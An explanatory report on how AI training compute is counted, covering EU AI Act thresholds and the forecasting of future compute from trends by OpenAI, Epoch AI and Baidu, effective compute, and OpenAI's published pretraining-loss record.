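A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes legally responsible for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If both stages update all the weights, the threshold is a third of the original number of tokens. For Beam's pretraining, that would be 7.9 trillion tokens, or about 11.9 trillion with LoRA, which takes fewer FLOPs per token.

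If the company does not know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOPs for others. The second limit can be much stricter, and would allow only about 250 billion tokens of full fine-tuning on a model like Beam. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough for the one-third rule to apply.

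The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Neither compute threshold had changed by late July 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July, still gives 10²⁵. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 10²³ as the current figure for general-purpose models and lists no change to either threshold in that month's amending law, the Digital Omnibus.

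Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

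Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. They argue that a threshold of 10²⁵ captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and more models than regulators can evaluate thoroughly. The argument for a lower threshold is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Which argument is stronger depends on whether the threshold should identify a fixed level of capability or the most advanced models of the day. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold.

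### One model on both sides of the line

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. One trillion of these are synthetic, selected from five trillion that another model of the same size generated. In reinforcement learning, the model generates two trillion tokens, all of which go through one scoring pass, and trains on a quarter of them.

| Item | FLOPs (× 10²⁴) | Running total (× 10²⁴) |
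|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 14 trillion tokens | 8.40 | 8.40 |
| Fine-tuning, 0.1 trillion tokens | 0.06 | 8.46 |
| Reinforcement learning: training on 0.5 trillion tokens | 0.30 | 8.76 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating 2 trillion tokens | 0.40 | 9.16 |
| Reinforcement learning: scoring 2 trillion tokens | 0.40 | 9.56 |
| Generating 5 trillion synthetic tokens | 1.00 | **10.56** |
| Failed runs | 2.00 | 12.56 |

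Epoch AI's main figure for this model would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Erben and colleagues' test gives 9.56 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold because the test excludes reusable synthetic data. Under the Commission's rules, the total is 10.56 × 10²⁴ if the synthetic data is private, so the model would legally be presumed to pose a systemic risk. If the data were public, the total would be 9.56 × 10²⁴.

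Small errors in the formula matter just as much this close to the threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed count that included attention was 7 percent higher than the 6ND estimate. The same correction to this model's pretraining would add 0.57 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and put the model over the threshold even with public data.

The Commission's total is 26 percent above the pretraining figure, which is less than the permitted error. But the threshold applies to the actual amount of computation, so a developer that knew it had left some out probably could not rely on the permitted error.

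The model could also cross the threshold after release, because the Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. With public data and no correction for attention, the developer has 0.44 × 10²⁴ FLOPs left before the threshold. More reinforcement learning with the same settings takes 5.5N FLOPs per generated token, so the model would reach the threshold after another 0.8 trillion generated tokens.

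## Using the count to project future compute

A forecaster who can project the sizes of future models and datasets can use the 6ND rule to estimate the FLOPs needed for training. If performance improves steadily with FLOPs, the forecaster can also use the total to predict how well the models will perform. Training time and cost can then be estimated from the speed and price of future chips, though every step of this projection is open to objection.

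### The premises

Forecasters can calculate the count from model and data size only if they know how the model uses its parameters. A 6ND estimate that ignores this is about 22 times too high for Beam and about seven times too low for the looped model of Geiping and colleagues. These errors are small compared with the growth that forecasters study, since the largest runs now take about two billion times as many FLOPs as AlexNet did in 2012. An error that multiplies every run's count by the same factor cancels out of the growth rate, but an error that grows over time distorts it. For example, if reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training each year, counting only pretraining underestimates growth.

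Model and data sizes are hard to project because they depend on how developers believe compute should be divided between them. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law favoured much larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues' law favoured increasing model and data size equally. Neither law determines how much compute a developer can afford, so extrapolating total compute directly, as OpenAI and Epoch AI do, avoids the problem.

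The premise that performance tracks the count is weaker. OpenAI named three drivers of progress (algorithms, data and compute) and tracked compute because it was the easiest to measure. That is a good reason to collect compute figures, but it doesn't show that compute alone predicts performance. Scaling laws are better support, because they show that loss falls smoothly with compute when the training method stays the same. Methods change over several years, so forecasters add a correction for better algorithms.

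Forecasting hardware separately also ignores that cheaper chips lead developers to train larger models. The separation still shows what must continue for a trend to hold, because growth in a run's FLOPs equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in FLOPs per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives annual growth of 3.5 times for training costs and 1.49 times for chip performance per dollar. The product is 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth in training compute, although the figures cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from higher spending, so a forecaster who doubts that spending can keep rising this fast should expect compute to grow more slowly.

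### OpenAI's 2018 trend

*AI and compute* compared the total training compute of about 15 well-known models, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The totals rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years.

OpenAI used two methods. One is the operation count it used for ResNet, with its factors of two and three. The other multiplies the chips' peak speed by the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33 percent. For AlexNet, the two calculations are:

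```
counting:   1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3
            = 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

chip time:  2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33
            = 0.0058 petaflop/s-days
```

These are OpenAI's figures, which include some rounding. The exact products are even closer, at 0.0056 and 0.0057. The methods also agreed fairly well for other models:

| Model | Counting (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
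|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq, translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG, images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap is a factor of 1.4. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two to three, or within a factor of ten for models before 2012.

The agreement is weak evidence for the factor of three, because the utilisation is an assumption. If the backward pass took only as many FLOPs as the forward pass, AlexNet's count would be 0.0036 petaflop/s-days. The chip-time method would match that count at a utilisation of about 20 percent, which is also plausible. The derivation from matrix products is a much better reason to use three.

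According to OpenAI, compute grew mainly because developers paid for more chips and ran them in parallel. Most large runs from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and those from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Some of this growth was a one-time gain from researchers learning to use hardware that companies could already buy. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years but warned that cost would eventually limit it. In 2018 the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and OpenAI described the world's total hardware spending of $1 trillion a year as a distant limit. Epoch AI now puts capital spending on AI alone at close to $1 trillion a year.

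### Later estimates of the trend

Epoch AI repeated OpenAI's analysis with more than 120 models in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. It concluded that forecasts based on OpenAI's trend had overestimated the pace by roughly a factor of two.

Epoch AI also suggested that a separate group of very large models, mostly from big companies, appeared around 2015 or 2016. These used 100 to 1,000 times more compute than other models of the same year, but their compute doubled only every ten months. The choice of which models count as large is somewhat arbitrary, though Epoch AI got similar trends with different cut-offs. Epoch AI also reported a 10-billion-fold increase in compute since 2010. Doubling every six months for 12 years gives only a 17-million-fold increase, but the jump to the group of very large models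 could account for the rest.

When information was missing, Epoch AI often assumed a utilisation of 10 percent, while OpenAI assumed 33 percent. Using 10 percent instead of 33 percent throughout would reduce every chip-time estimate to about a third of its value without changing the doubling time. Mixing the two would distort the trend if one were more common for older models.

The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database now belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data gives it as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero, at roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOPs in October 2017, gives very different results for that month:

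| Doubling time | Projection (FLOPs) | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 4.5 × 10³² | 470,000 times too high |
| 6 months (Epoch AI, 2022, all models) | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 37 times too high |
| 10 months (Epoch AI, 2022, very large models) | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | about a quarter |

The actual doubling time between these two models was 8.5 months. Starting from AlphaGo Zero makes the slower trends fit better, because it used far more compute than most models of its time. But it was the last point on OpenAI's chart, so a reader in 2018 would naturally have started there.

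Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 percent interval of four to six times a year. For all notable models since 2010, it estimates growth of 4.3 times a year, or a doubling every 5.7 months, which is close to the 2022 result.

Growth in training compute may slow soon. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training. It argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five.

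Chip production is another limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year. Leading developers can grow faster than that by taking a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely. Continuing from GPT-6 Astra for four years at each rate gives:

| Growth per year | Largest run, September 2030 (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| 5 times (recent trend) | 5.9 × 10²⁹ |
| 3.6 times (runs stop getting longer) | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
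| 2.5 times (growth limited to that of chip sales) | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |

These totals can be checked against hardware capacity. The largest known data centre has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. At 30 percent utilisation, it could perform about 1.05 × 10²⁸ FLOPs in nine months, 11 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That leaves room for more than a year of growth at the recent rate. If the capacity of the largest data centre also grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, a nine-month run in 2030 would reach 4.1 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, about 70 percent of what the recent trend requires. Training across several data centres could supply the rest, so continued growth until 2030 is possible but would use most of the spare capacity.

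### Baidu's projection from accuracy targets

Hestness and colleagues chose accuracy targets for five tasks and calculated the data, model size and FLOPs needed to reach them. This kind of forecast estimates how large a training run would be, but not when it would happen, because it does not extrapolate a trend over time.

They assumed that error falls as a power of the amount of data m, and that the model needed to fit the data grows as another power:

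```
error      ≈ α × m^βg       (βg between -0.5 and 0)
parameters ≈ σ × m^βp       (βp between 0.5 and 1)
```

They took the constants from earlier experiments on each task. For a language model that predicts one character at a time, the best existing result was 1.30 bits per character, where fewer bits mean better predictions. The target was 0.70, near an estimated lower limit for English text. With βg = −0.09 and βp = 0.89, this requires

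```
data:    (1.30 / 0.70)^(1/0.09) = 971 times as much
model:   971^0.89               = 456 times as large
```

When the exponent is small, a slight change in it changes the projection substantially. The paper's table lists βg as −0.092, which would give 836 times as much data and a model 399 times as large. Changing the exponent by 0.002 lowers the product of the two, and so the FLOPs, by a quarter.

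The results for all five tasks were:

| Task | Data | Model | Parameters | One epoch on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, by word | 100× | 23× | 23.8 billion | 84 years |
| Language, by character | 971× | 456× | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 750× | 90× | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 33× | 6.6× | 727 million | 93 days |
| Image classification | 81× | 12× | 732 million | 84 days |

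The 9,600 years, or 3.5 million days, are for a chip like NVIDIA's V100 running at 80 percent of its 32-bit peak of 15.67 trillion FLOP/s. Converting the time back into operations gives

**3.5 × 10⁶ days × 86,400 seconds × 0.8 × 15.67 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs**

The 6ND rule gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations for 146 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion characters. The difference is probably due to padding, since each batch runs as long as its longest example and steps are wasted on the shorter ones. The network runs for 150 steps per example, but the projected number of training steps implies an average of 118 characters per example.

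Developers have since completed training runs of this size and larger. Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters took ten times as many FLOPs, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 250 times as many. Beam took 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, slightly fewer than Baidu's character model, and its training lasted 22 days instead of 9,600 years. Reflection used 6,144 chips, each averaging about 22 times the speed Baidu had assumed, partly because the training used mainly 16-bit numbers.

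The projected FLOP count therefore proved much more accurate than the projected running time. Hestness and colleagues knew that nobody would train on a single chip, but they thought the language targets would need "significant innovation" in how developers divide the work. They correctly predicted that language would need far more compute than images or speech, and that models would reach hundreds of billions of parameters.

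Baidu's model-size exponents also look fairly accurate. If parameters grow with dataset size m as m^0.89 and compute is proportional to parameters times data, model size grows as C^0.47. For the word model, the corresponding exponent is 0.40. Hoffmann and colleagues later found 0.50. Kaplan and colleagues' value of 0.73, published a year after Baidu's paper, was further from that result. The comparison is loose because Baidu's exponents describe the model size needed to fit a dataset, not the size that makes the best use of a compute budget.

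Hestness and colleagues expected large recurrent networks and recommended chips with more memory and larger caches to suit them, but Transformers soon replaced these networks in language modelling. Transformers can process all the tokens of a training sequence at once, which lets chips compute large matrix products. The change did not invalidate the compute projection, because recurrent networks and Transformers both take about six training FLOPs per parameter for each step or token. Predicting single characters also became uncommon. A token covers about four characters of English, so a model that uses tokens needs about a quarter as many steps for the same text.

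### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer FLOPs. Forecasters account for this with *effective compute*, the number of FLOPs that a run would have needed to get the same result with the methods of an earlier reference year:

**effective compute = training FLOPs × efficiency gain since the reference year**

If each year training compute grows fivefold and efficiency doubles, effective compute grows tenfold. After four years, the FLOPs have grown 625-fold and effective compute 10,000-fold.

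Efficiency can improve quickly at small scale. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. According to 4o4-ai, 77 records by 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold improvement.

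The competition measures time, so some of the improvement comes from using the chips better. If the first run had achieved a third of the chips' peak speed, higher utilisation could have made training at most three times faster, and the number of FLOPs must have fallen at least tenfold. Lower-precision formats would make that minimum reduction smaller, because they raise the peak speed.

Results from small models don't necessarily carry over to large ones, but at least one did. Muon, a weight-update method that appeared in the third record, was later used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

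The efficiency gain can also depend on the size of the run, which makes a single multiplier misleading. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOPs but a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A forecaster who measured the gain on small models would underestimate the effective compute of the large run by a factor of 3.6. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, as they probably do. Frequent measurement helps outside forecasters less, because they can't see the results.

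Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, are a harder case. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, the best scores rose by six points a year for ordinary models, but by 14 a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, seemingly because of these models. It describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single trend. Even a forecaster in 2023 who had projected FLOPs perfectly would therefore have expected capabilities to improve less than half as fast as they did.

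### OpenAI's loss record

A company's pretraining loss over time should reflect both its compute and its algorithms. Developers rarely publish these figures, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence in AI models comes from learning to predict a large body of data, so the quality of those predictions is the measure to track. He wants developers to use it as a shared basis for safety limits.

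The chart uses *log-perplexity*, another name for the average loss per token. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69.

The test data came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model scoring about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

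METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the losses of the published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five to six months at the new rate, but roughly three years at the old one.

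If training FLOPs grow steadily at fivefold a year, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of −0.057 implies that loss should fall by about 9 percent a year, or 0.08 from GPT-4's level, which matches neither measured rate. For compute alone to produce the measured rates, training FLOPs would have had to grow about 1.5-fold a year before 2026 and nearly 30-fold a year since. These figures are rough because the exponent comes from much smaller models and from ordinary text, not code.

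OpenAI's chart shows dates but not training FLOPs. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against FLOPs, which would help separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Without that plot, the acceleration has at least three possible explanations.

OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. This would explain both the flat stretch and the sudden fall. The size of the total improvement also fits. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to about 24 times more compute under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, while fivefold annual growth over three and a half years would give 280 times more. However, the fit depends on the exponent and would be worse if a large part of the loss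 is irreducible.

Algorithms may instead have started to improve faster, perhaps because AI now helps to develop them. The best evidence for this concerns a different company, Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance.

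Measurement error could also partly explain the shape of the curve. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates progress after GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, but thezvi doubts that this explains the pattern.

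Catching up is the most economical explanation for a single company's sudden break. But it probably can't account for everything, given METR's estimate for Anthropic. Anthropic's own loss curve, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, also falls over time. (Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, also led the 2020 study of scaling laws.)

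### Capability without lower loss

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would miss much of the progress in capability. thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their losses were nearly equal, but o3 scored 149 on capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not reflect.

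Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much of the progress in open-weight reasoning models comes from outside pretraining. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture. It suggests that the share is about half, although this may not apply to the leading closed models.

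The reverse has happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's losses have fallen much faster than their earlier trend, while two capability indices have stayed on theirs. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, but this is a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed note.

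A forecast made from FLOPs alone depends on two relationships, from FLOPs to loss and from loss to capability, and both have changed since 2023. If loss improved faster because of better algorithms, that is a reason to raise forecasts of effective compute. If it improved faster because OpenAI was catching up, the same data are weak evidence of future growth, because those gains end once the company has caught up.

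### The size of the errors

An error in the count matters more when it is large compared with a year's growth. At five times a year, a factor of five is worth 12 months and a factor of 1.5 is worth three. The table converts the main errors this way:

| Source of error | Factor | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass counted as equal to the forward pass | 1.5 | 3 |
| Utilisation assumed to be 33 percent instead of 10 | 3.3 | 9 |
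| Undisclosed details, estimate labelled "Likely" | 10 | 17 |
| Undisclosed details, estimate labelled "Speculative" | 31 | 26 |
| Compute growth of 2.5 times a year instead of 5, after four years | 16 | 21 |
| Efficiency doubling each year but left out, after four years | 16 | 21 |

The error from the backward-forward ratio is the smallest of these and the easiest to correct. It cancels out of growth rates, but it still matters when comparing a total with a legal threshold or working out how many chips a run needs.

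Utilisation affects a count only if the analyst derives the count from chip time. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI prefers to count operations for this reason. But counting requires the numbers of parameters and tokens, which many leading developers no longer publish.

Missing information is now a larger problem than imperfect formulas. The 90 percent intervals for Epoch AI's "Likely" and "Speculative" compute estimates extend by factors of 10 and 31, respectively, in each direction. About half of its 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models. A trend fitted to the rest could be wrong if compute is growing fastest at the developers that stopped publishing this information.

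When other information is scarce, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates can help fill in a trend, but we can't use them to test whether performance tracks compute, because the method assumes that it does. They also become inaccurate when algorithms improve. If a new model reaches a given score with a quarter of the FLOPs that older models needed, an estimate based on the older models will be four times the compute it actually used.

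Unlike the other errors, the error from algorithmic progress grows over time. A wrong backward-forward ratio is still off by a factor of 1.5 after ten years, while efficiency that doubles each year grows by a factor of 1,024. A forecaster can correct the ratio with a calculation, but has to estimate future efficiency gains from past ones. OpenAI's record shows that the rate of these gains can change within a few months.
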